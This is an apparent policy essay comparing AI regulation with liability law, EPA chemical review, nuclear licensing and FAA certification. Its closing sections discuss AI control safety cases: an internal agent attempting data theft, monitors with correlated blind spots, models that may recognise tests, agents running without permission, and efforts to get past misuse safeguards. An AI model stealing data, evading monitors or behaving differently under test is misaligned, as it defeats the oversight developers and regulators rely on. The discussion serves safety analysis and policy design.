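A plaintiff usually has to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. This requirement can defeat every claim even when the total harm is very large. In a hypothetical example, 10 million teenagers use a chatbot, and 5% of them, or 500,000, would have developed serious depression without it. If the chatbot raises the rate from 5% to 6.5%, there will be 650,000 cases, 150,000 of them caused by the chatbot. The chance that it caused any particular case is then 150,000/650,000, or about 23%. None of the 650,000 could win with these statistics alone.

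If the product multiplies the risk by *R*, the share of cases it caused is (*R* − 1)/*R*, which passes 50% only when *R* is greater than 2. Many courts use this doubling of risk as a rough threshold for statistical evidence. The threshold can also produce too much liability. If *R* were 2.1, the company might have to compensate all 1,050,000 depressed users, although it had harmed only 550,000 of them.

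Evidence about an individual can avoid this problem. Chat records may show the messages a model sent someone the night before a suicide attempt, which is far more evidence than most people harmed by a chemical have. Such records are much less help to job applicants whom a hiring tool ranked lower without their knowledge.

Many losses are also too small to justify a lawsuit. If an AI agent's mistakes cost 20 million people $40 each, the total is $800 million, but no lawyer will take a $40 case. A class action can combine the claims if they are similar enough, though many companies' terms of service require customers to go to arbitration one at a time. Product liability also generally excludes purely financial losses, so it would do little for people who lost their jobs. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) observes that plaintiffs have had little success against technology companies, and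 proposes licensing AI engineers as a profession instead.

The damage from a catastrophe could exceed everything an AI company owns. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Anthropic's planned share offering might value the company at up to $2 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable. Even if Anthropic could sell itself at that price after causing a similar pandemic, it could pay only an eighth of the cost.

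This weakens the incentive to prevent the disaster. Let *L* be the loss, *A* the company's assets and *d* the amount by which a precaution lowers the probability of the loss. The precaution is worth up to *dL* to society, but when *A* is smaller than *L*, it saves the company at most *dA* in expected damages. For example, if *L* is $16 trillion, *A* is $2 trillion and *d* is 1 in 1,000, society should be willing to spend up to $16 billion on the precaution, but a company that cared only about liability would spend no more than $2 billion.

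### Letting courts judge after the fact

The best argument for liability is that it does not require a regulator to foresee the harm. An agency tests for the dangers its staff have thought of, while a company that expects to pay for whatever goes wrong has a reason to look for the others. Its engineers also know the model better than officials do. Under negligence law, a company can be liable for a harm that surprised it if a reasonable developer should have foreseen the danger, even if no government agency had written a rule against it.

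The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when companies know more about the risk than the regulator does, and it costs less to run because courts act only when someone has suffered harm. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the damage or would probably escape a lawsuit. Frontier AI has both sets of features, which is a reason to use liability for ordinary injuries and add rules for dangers that could bankrupt a developer. Schonander and MacCarthy similarly propose one law for consumer harms and another for catastrophic ones.

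Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has suggested a way to make liability work for catastrophes too. When a developer causes a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, a court would add punitive damages for the risk of that disaster. If the accident had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $16 trillion loss, the extra damages would be $1.6 billion, which a large developer could pay before a disaster bankrupted it. However, the jury would need to estimate that probability with no better evidence than a regulator has.

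Courts can also act only on accidents that someone brings to them. Clayton told an interviewer in October that the task force was considering requiring AI developers to report incidents, according to MeriTalk. Such reports would make existing law more useful, because the owner of a hacked website cannot sue a developer without knowing whose agent broke in. A reporting requirement would probably need a new law, or at least a new rule, and an agency to receive the reports.

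## Chemicals regulation and pollution that lasts

A court can make a company pay for contaminating a river, but nobody can recover the chemical once it has spread through the water, mud and fish. Since 1979, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried to identify long-lasting chemicals before companies sell them. Its record is mixed, but few other regulators have as much experience with irreversible releases.

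### The forever-chemicals argument

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI systems to PFAS, a family of industrial chemicals found in raincoats, food packaging and now most people's blood. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. The essay argues that some harms from AI will similarly build up from small exposures and affect only some of the people exposed, with no way to tell which people, while other harms will be obvious at once.

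Second, the essay claims that the science of measuring such harm is immature, as it was for chemicals in the 1970s. Instruments had begun to detect chemicals at parts per billion, but regulators had no agreed way to judge the risk of such small doses. Four federal agencies produced very different risk estimates from the same studies because they made different assumptions.

The assumptions can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose a study finds that a chemical gives cancer to 10% of rats at 1,000 times the dose that people receive. That result is consistent with risk falling in proportion to dose, in which case the chemical will cause cancer in one person in 10,000, or 33,000 people in a population of 330 million. It is also consistent with a safe threshold above the human dose, in which case the chemical will cause no cancer in people.

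In 1983 the National Research Council proposed a standard method for assessing risk in a report known as the Red Book. Scientists would identify the hazard, work out how harm changes with dose, estimate people's exposure and combine the results. Officials would then decide separately how much risk to accept. The essay recommends the same separation for AI, because when a developer declares a model fit for release, outsiders often cannot tell how much that judgment depended on the choice of tests.

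Its third, political claim is that whoever chooses the default assumptions largely controls the conclusions. The EPA's deputy administrator recently told staff to stop using the program that had produced the government's standard chemical assessments for nearly forty years, and to leave the work to the agency's policy offices. The essay also warns experts against dismissing what angers the public, such as AI companions aimed at children, because people who feel ignored stop trusting the experts on everything else.

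*De-Risking Environmental Law* (Boyd, 2024) is much less favorable to the Red Book's method, arguing that formal risk assessment has mostly slowed regulators down by turning political disputes into endless arguments about technique. The EPA's reassessment of the cancer risk from dioxin had been under way for more than thirty years, with estimates that differed by a factor of about 1,000.

This is a serious problem for the essay's proposal, since AI companies could also argue about evaluation methods for decades. A law therefore has to specify what happens while the science is unfinished. One option is a flat prohibition, like the one Congress passed in 1958 on any food additive shown to cause cancer in people or animals at any dose. Critics later complained that the rats in some studies had received unrealistic amounts. The EPA's review of new chemicals is a less drastic option.

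### How the EPA reviews a new chemical

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical. The agency has 90 days to review the notice and can extend the review by another 90. Before 2016, the company could go ahead if the time ran out. The EPA allowed about 80% of new chemicals onto the market without a formal finding on their risk, according to the EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*.

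Congress reversed the default in 2016. Now nobody may manufacture the chemical until the agency has made one of five findings, which EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act* sets out:

1. The chemical presents an unreasonable risk, so the EPA must act to protect against it.
2. There is too little information to judge, so the EPA must issue an order limiting or prohibiting the chemical.
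3. The chemical may present an unreasonable risk, which also requires an order.
4. The company will make a lot of it, and a lot may reach people or the environment. This requires an order even without evidence of harm.
5. The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, so the company may start.

The agency cannot consider costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, and it must consider people who are unusually exposed or susceptible. If the agency misses the deadline, it generally refunds the fee, but the company still has to wait for a decision.

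An order might limit releases into rivers, require protective equipment or require toxicity tests once production reaches a certain volume. It binds only the company that sent the notice. The EPA therefore usually follows it with a rule requiring any other company to give 90 days' notice before using the chemical in a way the order does not allow, as the EPA's *Actions under TSCA Section 5* explains. An AI law would need a similar rule, because one company may release a model and another may retrain it for a use the first never intended.

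The EPA rarely refuses a chemical. Between June 2016 and April 2025 it completed 2,267 cases. It allowed 777 chemicals or new uses without restrictions and 1,001 with them, and companies withdrew 466. It blocked 23, and a court later threw out nine of those orders. EPA review probably stopped more than 23, since some companies may have withdrawn because they expected a refusal.

The main weakness of this system is that the law doesn't require a minimum amount of data on a new chemical, as EPA (2024) acknowledges. The agency's scientists often have to predict a chemical's behaviour from its structure and from similar chemicals. When they lack data, they tend to assume a "reasonable worst case", which gives the company a reason to pay for tests that might show that the risk is lower.

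An AI regulator could copy that presumption but would have more trouble with the predictions. Arbel and colleagues point out that developers are sometimes surprised by what their models can do, and researchers keep finding new uses for existing ones. ChatGPT, for example, was trained on language but turned out to play chess well.

### Half-lives of two and six months

The chemicals that worry the EPA most are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic. They break down slowly, build up in living things and cause harm. The pesticide DDT is the classic example. EPA's *Category for Persistent, Bioaccumulative, and Toxic New Chemical Substances* (1999) set two levels of concern:

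| | Company may sell under controls while it tests | Ban until the company has tested |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life in the environment | More than 2 months | More than 6 months |
| Concentration in fish compared with water | At least 1,000 times | At least 5,000 times |
| Toxicity | Company develops data where necessary | Company develops data where necessary |

The half-life is the time it takes for half of the chemical to break down. If the half-life is two months, less than 2% of a single release remains after a year. If it is six months, 25% remains.

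The difference matters more when a factory keeps releasing the chemical. The amount in the environment then levels off at *rh*/ln 2, where *r* is the amount released per month and *h* is the half-life in months. At one tonne a month, that is about 2.9 tonnes for a half-life of two months, 8.7 tonnes for six months and 173 tonnes for ten years. If the chemical never breaks down, the amount keeps rising.

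Bioaccumulation then concentrates the remaining chemical in organisms. At a ratio of 5,000, fish living in water with one microgram of the chemical per litre can contain five milligrams per kilogram.

To belong to the category, a chemical must be persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic. Companies normally test for persistence and bioaccumulation first because those tests are cheaper. If the chemical breaks down quickly or does not build up, they can usually stop. Otherwise they study its effects on rats, fish and water fleas. Calcium persists and accumulates in the body, but it does not qualify because the EPA does not consider it toxic.

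The EPA admits that science does not identify two months as the correct threshold. It chose a cautious number partly because of a group of chemicals it had reviewed in 1990. It had allowed their use only where concentrations in the water would not exceed one microgram per litre, and had warned the company of a possible long-term risk. It could not quantify that risk because its assessments typically covered only one year of releases. In 1998 the chemicals turned up in fish fillets and river sediment. Under the later policy, the EPA would probably have demanded a measured half-life first.

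The policy set no minimum level of exposure, because even very small releases of these chemicals can do harm. EDF (2023), an environmental group, objected when the EPA proposed to take expected releases into account. The agency has since made PFAS and some other persistent chemicals ineligible for its exemptions for chemicals with low volumes or low releases.

### Europe's demand for data

The European Union's 2006 chemicals law, known as REACH, has a stricter rule about evidence, summed up in the article title "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must first register it and submit safety information. The required information increases at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. The law also covered chemicals that were already on sale, with deadlines running to 2018.

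When data are missing, an American official has to predict a chemical's risk, while a European official can point out that the registration is incomplete. But a registered chemical has not necessarily been approved. The European Chemicals Agency checks that each file is complete and examines only a sample in detail, so a company can sell a chemical on the basis of poor studies.

A rule like this would suit an AI regulator with few staff. Developers would have to submit the results of specified tests before release, and the regulator could keep a model off the market without proving it was dangerous. The amount of testing could rise with the number of users, as it rises with tonnage for chemicals in Europe. The rule would be only as effective as the tests, though, and the regulator would have to examine the most capable models itself.

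### Old chemicals, asbestos and PFAS

America's worst failures have involved chemicals that were already in use. The 1976 law exempted about 62,000 of them from the review of new chemicals. It also put the burden of proof on the EPA, which had to show that a chemical might be dangerous or that exposure was substantial before it could order tests. This was hard to show without tests, so the burden of proof led to gaps in the data. In the law's first three decades, the agency required testing for fewer than 200 of these chemicals and restricted only five.

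There was plenty of evidence, by contrast, that asbestos killed people. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA issued a rule to phase out most uses. The Fifth Circuit struck down most of the rule in 1991 because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the "least burdensome" approach (Bergeson & Campbell, *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge*, 2025). The main problem was the statute, which required the agency to show this until Congress removed the requirement in 2016.

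In 2024 the EPA banned several uses of the last type of asbestos still in American commerce, and it linked asbestos to more than 40,000 American deaths a year. Under President Trump, the agency planned to reconsider the ban but decided against it after an outcry, according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration pulls back on plans to rewrite Biden-era asbestos ban* (2025). On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed challenges from both industry and public-health groups without deciding whether the rule was lawful.

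The Fifth Circuit held that general claims of increased exposure to asbestos did not give unions and advocacy groups the right to sue, as National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* (2026) explains. This reasoning matters for any population-level risk, because a small increase in everyone's risk may not count as an injury to anyone in particular. People who think an AI regulator has been too lenient could face the same difficulty.

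DuPont had data on PFAS that the government lacked, although the 1976 law already required companies to promptly report evidence of substantial risk. In 2005 DuPont agreed to a $10.25 million penalty to settle charges that it had withheld information about one of these chemicals. The penalty was small for a company of its size, and the information was decades late. The EPA set its first national limits on PFAS in drinking water in 2024, 63 years after the rat studies.

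The EPA's powers over new chemicals were little help against old uses. In December 2023 it ordered the company Inhance to stop producing PFAS while treating plastic containers. The Fifth Circuit cancelled the orders three months later, according to Mondaq's *EPA Exceeds Statutory Authority In PFAS Fluorination Case* (2024), because the process had not changed since 1983 and so was not a "new" use. When the EPA wrote the rule it was trying to enforce, it had not known that the process produced PFAS.

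A more recent case, over the common solvent methylene chloride, bears directly on general-purpose AI. In 2020 the EPA examined 53 uses of the solvent and found an unreasonable risk in 47. It later replaced those findings with a single judgement on the whole chemical and prohibited most uses. In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out the rule and held that the law requires a separate judgement for each use (National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA* (2026)). Nobody could list every use of a frontier model the way the EPA listed 53 uses of a solvent. If Congress wants a regulator to judge the model itself, it should say so explicitly.

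### Reviews that take a year

The 2016 reforms fixed much of the statute but exposed a shortage of money and staff. The number of findings the EPA had to make rose roughly fivefold. GAO (2023) found that the agency typically met the 90-day limit less than 10% of the time between 2017 and 2022. In early 2026 it had 446 notices under review, 307 of which had been waiting at least a year, according to the American Chemistry Council (2026), the industry's trade association.

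At a Senate hearing in March 2026, an industry witness blamed vague phrases such as "may present unreasonable risk" for leading the EPA to restrict nearly everything, even chemicals it had listed elsewhere as safer ingredients. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the agency's chemicals office under President Biden, blamed staff losses, saying about a quarter of EPA staff had left in the past year (National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026)). Both explanations are plausible, but clearer wording would not replace the scientists who left. The agency's authority to charge companies fees also expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

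A House draft bill from January 2026 would speed up chemical reviews partly by considering only the uses that the company names, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026). The current law also covers uses that the EPA can reasonably foresee. The narrower version would be a mistake for AI, because a developer would name writing and programming, and the regulator would have no reason to look at cyberattacks.

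### Open weights as a lasting release

A regulator could judge an open-weight model by the same three properties as a chemical. A release is permanent once strangers have copied the weights, so the regulator would not need a laboratory test for persistence. Accumulation would be the number of copies, retrained versions and products built on the model, which model-hosting websites could partly count. For toxicity, testers would remove the safeguards, record how much time and money that took, and measure how much the model helped someone carry out a dangerous task.

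The EPA's two levels could also apply to AI models. If a model gave some dangerous help, the developer could offer it only through its own servers while testing continued. If it gave a lot, the weights would stay private until the developer showed that the danger was manageable. Keeping the weights private is milder than banning a chemical, because the company could still sell access to the model. As the calcium example shows, persistence alone does not justify restrictions, so a model that can only help with homework could be allowed to stay on people's laptops indefinitely.

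The analogy has weaknesses. PFAS in drinking water can harm people without anyone intending it, whereas model weights do nothing until someone runs them, and most people who run them have harmless purposes. Unlike PFAS in a river, a permanent copy of the weights also has lasting benefits. A hospital can keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt, and security staff can use it to find flaws before attackers do.

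A model file also has no half-life, but the harm it can do may shrink as defences improve. Suppose attackers use an open model to break into 1,000 computer systems in the first year, and better defences halve that number every year. The total will never exceed 2,000, even if the model lasts forever. If the number falls by only 10% a year, the total approaches 10,000. If attackers improve their methods as fast as defenders do, the number stays at 1,000 a year and the total grows without limit.

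The more useful number is therefore how long defenders need to halve the damage. A regulator could estimate this by testing an old model against up-to-date software every six months. This time will differ between dangers. A software company can send out a fix within days, although some hospitals will run unpatched machines for years. Vaccines against a new virus take much longer than a software fix to develop and distribute.

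Developers will also say that withholding a model achieves nothing if an equally capable one is already available. This is often fair, and the EPA already compares a new chemical with the substitutes on the market. But a series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, could all pass if each were compared only with the models already available, so the regulator should also compare each one with a fixed baseline, such as what an attacker could do with the models of two years earlier.

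### Measuring exposure

Government scientists regularly test blood from a sample of the population, so they know that nearly all Americans have PFAS in their blood without having to rely on manufacturers' sales figures. They can also test stored samples for chemicals that nobody was worried about when the blood was taken.

A regulator could recruit a representative panel of people who agreed to share records of their AI use. It would track how many hours they spent with each model, what they used it for and how often they followed its advice. It would also need to find out how often AI affected people who had not chosen to use it, for example when they applied for a loan. Old versions of models would be the equivalent of stored blood. If developers had to keep them, researchers could test the version people were using when a problem began.

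Cumulative assessment would then consider exposures together. Boyd notes that people are exposed to chemicals in complex mixtures, which regulators struggle to assess because they usually study one chemical at a time. AI has a similar problem, which is fairly easy to calculate.

Suppose five employers each use a hiring tool that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the tools make independent mistakes, the chance that all five reject a given good applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five tools run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is 1 in 10. An auditor who tested each tool separately would find the same 10% error rate in both cases. To detect the difference, a regulator would have to measure how many employers in a local job market rely on the same model and how often their mistakes coincide. It would then be reviewing the job market as a whole, which no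 product-safety agency does.

### Paying for the cleanup

Superfund, America's main law on contaminated land, can make companies pay to clean up pollution even if they were not careless and the dumping was legal at the time. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's decision to apply it to the two most common PFAS (Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA Forever Chemicals Rules*). The essay on forever chemicals suggests that Superfund may have lessons for AI.

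People can repair the damage done with a model even though they can't remove all its copies. After a wave of AI-assisted break-ins, that might mean replacing stolen passwords, rebuilding hospital computers and fixing the flaws that let the attackers in. The regulator would measure what those repairs cost. Working out who should pay would be harder. Investigators can sample a contaminated site because it stays in place, but the victim of a break-in may never learn which model the attacker used.

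Taxes on chemicals and petroleum help Superfund clean up polluted sites where no responsible company can be found. A fee on frontier developers could similarly fund emergency repairs. It would do little to make any one developer more careful, since companies would pay the same whether or not they were careful, and it would be hard to collect from a foreign developer that gives its model away. Its main advantage is that victims could get their computers fixed without first winning a lawsuit.

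### Data centres

Nobody reviews AI's use of electricity and water model by model. Local governments usually decide whether a company may build a data centre. State utility commissions influence who pays for new power lines. Water utilities and state agencies handle the water supply. State or local air regulators issue permits for generators under federal clean-air law. A project generally needs a federal environmental review only if it involves a federal decision, such as the use of public land.

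Data centres use enough electricity and water to justify this attention. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4% of the national total, and expected their share to reach between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. It also estimated that they consumed about 66 billion litres of water on site in 2023. These figures cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and process payments.

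The reviews can lag behind construction. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines at its data centre for months before the county health department issued a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. Neighbours complained about the exhaust, and the remedy was to limit the turbines' emissions.

These reviews apply to sites partly because the effects are hard to divide among models. A developer may train a model in one state and run it in ten others, and a single building may run hundreds of models for different customers. Only the companies' records would show how much of the building's power each model used.

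## Nuclear plants and airliners: licensing against numerical risk limits

A nuclear licence, like a data-centre permit, applies to a particular site, but it also covers the reactor and the company that runs it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both use the failure rates of individual parts to estimate how often a disaster would happen, then compare the estimate with a numerical limit. They rely on estimates because they can't wait for meltdowns or crash airliners to measure the rate directly.

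### What a nuclear licence covers

Most American reactors now operating needed two approvals, a construction permit and then an operating licence. Since 1989, a company has been able to apply for both together. It can also get a site approved before choosing a reactor, or use a standard design that the NRC has already certified (NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*). Control-room operators need individual licences, and NRC inspectors work full-time at each plant.

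An AI regulator could divide its work in the same way, examining a model once and then separately judging the security and staff of each company that wanted to run it. This would save a lot of repeated work if the model stayed the same for long enough.

### How safe is safe enough

In 1954 Congress told nuclear regulators to ensure "adequate protection" of the public and left them to decide what that meant. They relied on defence in depth, which uses several barriers so that no single failure releases radiation. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel holds the tubes, and a containment building surrounds the vessel. Until 1975 nobody had a method for calculating the remaining risk.

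The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 increased the pressure for a clearer standard. In 1986 the NRC adopted two numerical objectives, as NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* explains:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
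- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

In industry guidance for new types of reactor, these limits come to 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million a year.

In practice, NRC staff often use a simpler benchmark, that damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. This is easier to calculate because it doesn't depend on the wind or on how quickly people evacuate. The commission called it "very useful" in 1990 but declined to make such numbers a condition of licensing because the estimates were too uncertain. If a plant's estimated risk of core damage is above the benchmark, the NRC expects that any change the owner proposes will lower the risk or leave it unchanged.

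The risk is higher across a whole industry than at a single reactor. If 100 reactors each exactly met the benchmark, the chance of at least one core-damage accident in 40 years would be about 33%. The containment building should prevent a large release in most such accidents.

The two objectives also limit the risk to each person, so they stay the same if ten times as many people live nearby. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed adding limits on total deaths, with extra weight for large accidents. It would have counted N early deaths in an accident as N^1.2, so 1,000 early deaths would have counted as almost 4,000. Under the final policy, the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other ways of making electricity, but the policy sets no numerical limit on that risk.

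The NRC has no numerical goal for contaminated land either. In 1997 its staff pointed out that Chernobyl had shown how much contamination mattered, but in 2000 they advised against a goal because their methods for predicting contamination were too weak. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the commission chose only to update its guidance on costs and benefits. So even the regulator with the most developed system of risk limits has left much of the environmental and lasting harm out of them. An AI regulator that set a limit only on deaths could make the same mistake by leaving out, for example, the harm from a cyberattack that shut down banks for a month.

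### Multiplying failures

These estimates come from probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, work out which safety systems would then have to fail, multiply the probabilities along each path, and add up the results.

One important path to an accident begins when a plant loses grid power. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel stays hot and still needs cooling. Diesel generators should start. If they fail, the operators must rely on batteries and on pumps driven by steam or diesel until someone restores power.

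| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Plant loses grid power | 0.036 times a year |
| Backup power fails during the next eight hours | 1 in 900 |
| Remaining pumps and repairs fail to save the core | 1 in 10 (invented) |
| Core damage by this path | 4 in a million per year |

The first number comes from Idaho National Laboratory's *Reevaluation of Station Blackout Risk at Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2005 study of 103 reactors. The second is an industry average from *System Study* (Ma, Kvarfordt and colleagues, 2019). The result is close to the 3 in a million the laboratory calculated from detailed models of every plant.

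These calculations are useful even if the total is wrong, because they show where a plant is weak. Older studies found that blackouts accounted for 70% or more of the risk at some plants. In 1988 the NRC required every plant to be able to survive a blackout for a set time, and some owners added generators. The estimated risk from blackouts later fell from about 20 in a million per year to 3 in a million. Part of the drop came from better modelling, but the laboratory mainly credits more reliable generators.

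Most of Idaho National Laboratory's failure rates for the diesel generators came from planned tests. The laboratory found that the generators seemed to do somewhat worse in the smaller number of real emergencies, although that finding rests on only six failures. An AI regulator has even more reason to expect better performance in tests than in real use from a model that may recognise a test.

### When one cause defeats every backup

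Multiplying failure probabilities works only if the failures are independent or if engineers account for the connection between them. Suppose a plant has two generators and each fails one time in 30. If the failures are independent, both will fail one time in 900. But if 5% of each generator's failures come from something that also stops the other, such as contaminated fuel, both will fail about one time in 375.

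The NRC's models include estimates of such shared failures, but a large enough shared cause can outweigh the rest of the calculation. If a flood that disabled the grid connection, the generators and the pumps together happened once in 10,000 years, it would cause core damage 25 times as often as the path in the table. The Idaho study left out earthquakes, fires and floods at the plant itself. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the grid connection, the tsunami that followed flooded most of the generators, and three reactors melted down.

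Commercial reactors worldwide have had five major meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. That rate, one per 4,000 reactor-years, is worse than the NRC's benchmark. The comparison is crude, because it mixes very different designs and the three meltdowns at Fukushima had one cause. But it's a good reason to doubt any estimate that relies on several backups never failing together.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

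The FAA says a failure that would probably destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators based this limit on past accidents. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted system failures in new aircraft to cause no more than one serious accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them.

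No manufacturer could prove this rate by flying. The rule of three requires 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft more than 340 years of non-stop flight. So engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts, as they do for reactors. The FAA also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

The FAA reviews evidence of how engineers wrote aircraft software rather than asking for its failure rate, because software doesn't wear out like a pump. It requires more evidence when a mistake could do more damage. For the most critical programs, engineers must trace the code back to written requirements and test it thoroughly against them. A frontier model would fail this kind of review because its behaviour comes from training, and nobody can trace its billions of numerical parameters to a list of requirements.

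The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to make many of the compliance findings on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than government staff do, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. In the years around the 737 MAX crashes, fewer than 50 FAA employees oversaw about 1,500 Boeing staff who did this work.

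### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading on a Lion Air flight made MCAS push the nose down again and again until the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 the same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing another 157.

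MCAS worked as designed. Boeing's main error was underestimating how bad a false activation would be. It rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", a category for which the FAA allows about one failure in 100,000 flight hours. Had Boeing rated it "catastrophic", the FAA would have required failures to be 10,000 times rarer and would not have allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor.

The lower rating depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within a few seconds. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but without the many alarms that a failed sensor would also set off. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. During development, Boeing gave the software much more power to move the tail, and some of the FAA officials responsible for the safety review did not know about the change.

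The FAA had another chance to act after the first crash. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of roughly 45 years. That estimate was high enough to justify grounding the aircraft, but the agency didn't ground it. An average of one crash every three years may have made it seem safe to remind pilots of the emergency procedure while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

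Congress changed the system in December 2020 but kept delegation. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA has to check the assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates certain critical findings, and it approves the manufacturers' employees who will make them. Congress also banned managers from interfering with those employees and strengthened protection for whistleblowers, which *Certified Safe* recommends for AI companies too.

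These changes were sensible but focused on design. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. The FAA then limited Boeing's production and sent more inspectors to its factories.

Regulators would be tempted to delegate AI reviews too, but Boeing's case suggests that the government should at least decide for itself which failures count as catastrophic. Private auditors would have some of the same conflicts of interest if the developer chose and paid them.

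### What a frontier AI licence would need

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the government could restrict dangerous AI, treats nuclear licensing as a model for preventing accidents. A licence could require developers to build in protections against model theft and to cut some systems off from outside networks. But a licence with numerical limits would need several things that AI regulators don't yet have.

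Nuclear engineers can estimate failure rates from records of generators starting, running and breaking down at about 100 reactors over two decades. But an AI developer's failure rates for its filters could be out of date as soon as the attackers or the model changed.

The regulator would also need to define what the system includes. A reactor has a fixed set of pumps and valves, and "core damage" is a definite event whose probability engineers can estimate. An AI agent may use any website or program it can reach, so nobody could list all the paths to an accident. The regulator could still choose an event that comes before the worst harm, such as the theft of a model or an agent running on outside computers without permission, much as the NRC uses core damage in place of deaths.

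Such events, including the Hugging Face break-in, may be common enough to count, unlike meltdowns. A single case among five leading developers in two years would be a rate of one per ten developer-years. The break-in was far less serious than a meltdown, but a regulator that counted such events could see whether their rate was rising or falling without waiting for a catastrophe.

Counting failures requires a record of incidents. Nuclear plants must report serious equipment failures and unplanned shutdowns, and airlines and pilots report many near misses. AI developers would also have to report events that caused no harm, because those show how often the first protections fail.

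On-site inspectors would be the easiest part to copy, because there are so few companies to inspect. They would need to see internal tests and unreleased models, and the regulator would have to move them between companies regularly so that they didn't become too friendly with the people they inspect.

Writing the rules would take longer. The NRC needed seven years after Three Mile Island to adopt its safety goals, then spent several more trying to define a "large release" of radiation before giving up in 1993. Mark and Scher think slow administrative procedures are the biggest obstacle to approving AI models, and the NRC's experience supports their view.

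### Safety cases where nobody knows the rate

When a regulator cannot set a meaningful numerical limit, it can ask for a safety case, the developer's argument that a system is safe enough. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. Each company has to identify the dangers on its own platform, so the same rules can cover very different platforms.

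Researchers have begun to write safety cases for AI. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses an AI agent internally and worries that it might steal data. A team of testers modifies the agent to attempt the theft, and the developer measures how often its safeguards stop it. The safety case must then show that the testers brought out the agent's full ability to steal, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the tests, and that the developer was cautious in predicting real behaviour from the test results.

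This approach accounts for an adversary, which ordinary sampling does not, because the testers try to make the safeguards fail. But the safeguards can still fail together, like two generators that share a fuel supply. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 thefts a year, and each of two AI monitors misses one in 100. If their mistakes are independent, one theft will get past both every ten years on average. If both are versions of the same model and miss the same thefts, ten will succeed every year. A regulator would need the monitors tested together, using attacks designed to fool both.

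*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) considers human attackers. Testers measure how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards, and the developer uses this to estimate how many people would give up. The developer can update the estimate after release if someone finds an easier method. This is a big improvement on a single test before launch, but the estimate of how many people want to cause a disaster is still mostly guesswork.

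Anthropic tried something similar with a real model in October 2025. Its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 concluded that the risk of the model's own misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. METR, an outside evaluator, agreed with the conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument. Anthropic published a second report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. Outsiders can use these reports to criticise particular steps in the reasoning, but a regulator could not compare "very low" with a numerical limit, and Anthropic decided for itself whether the risk was acceptable.

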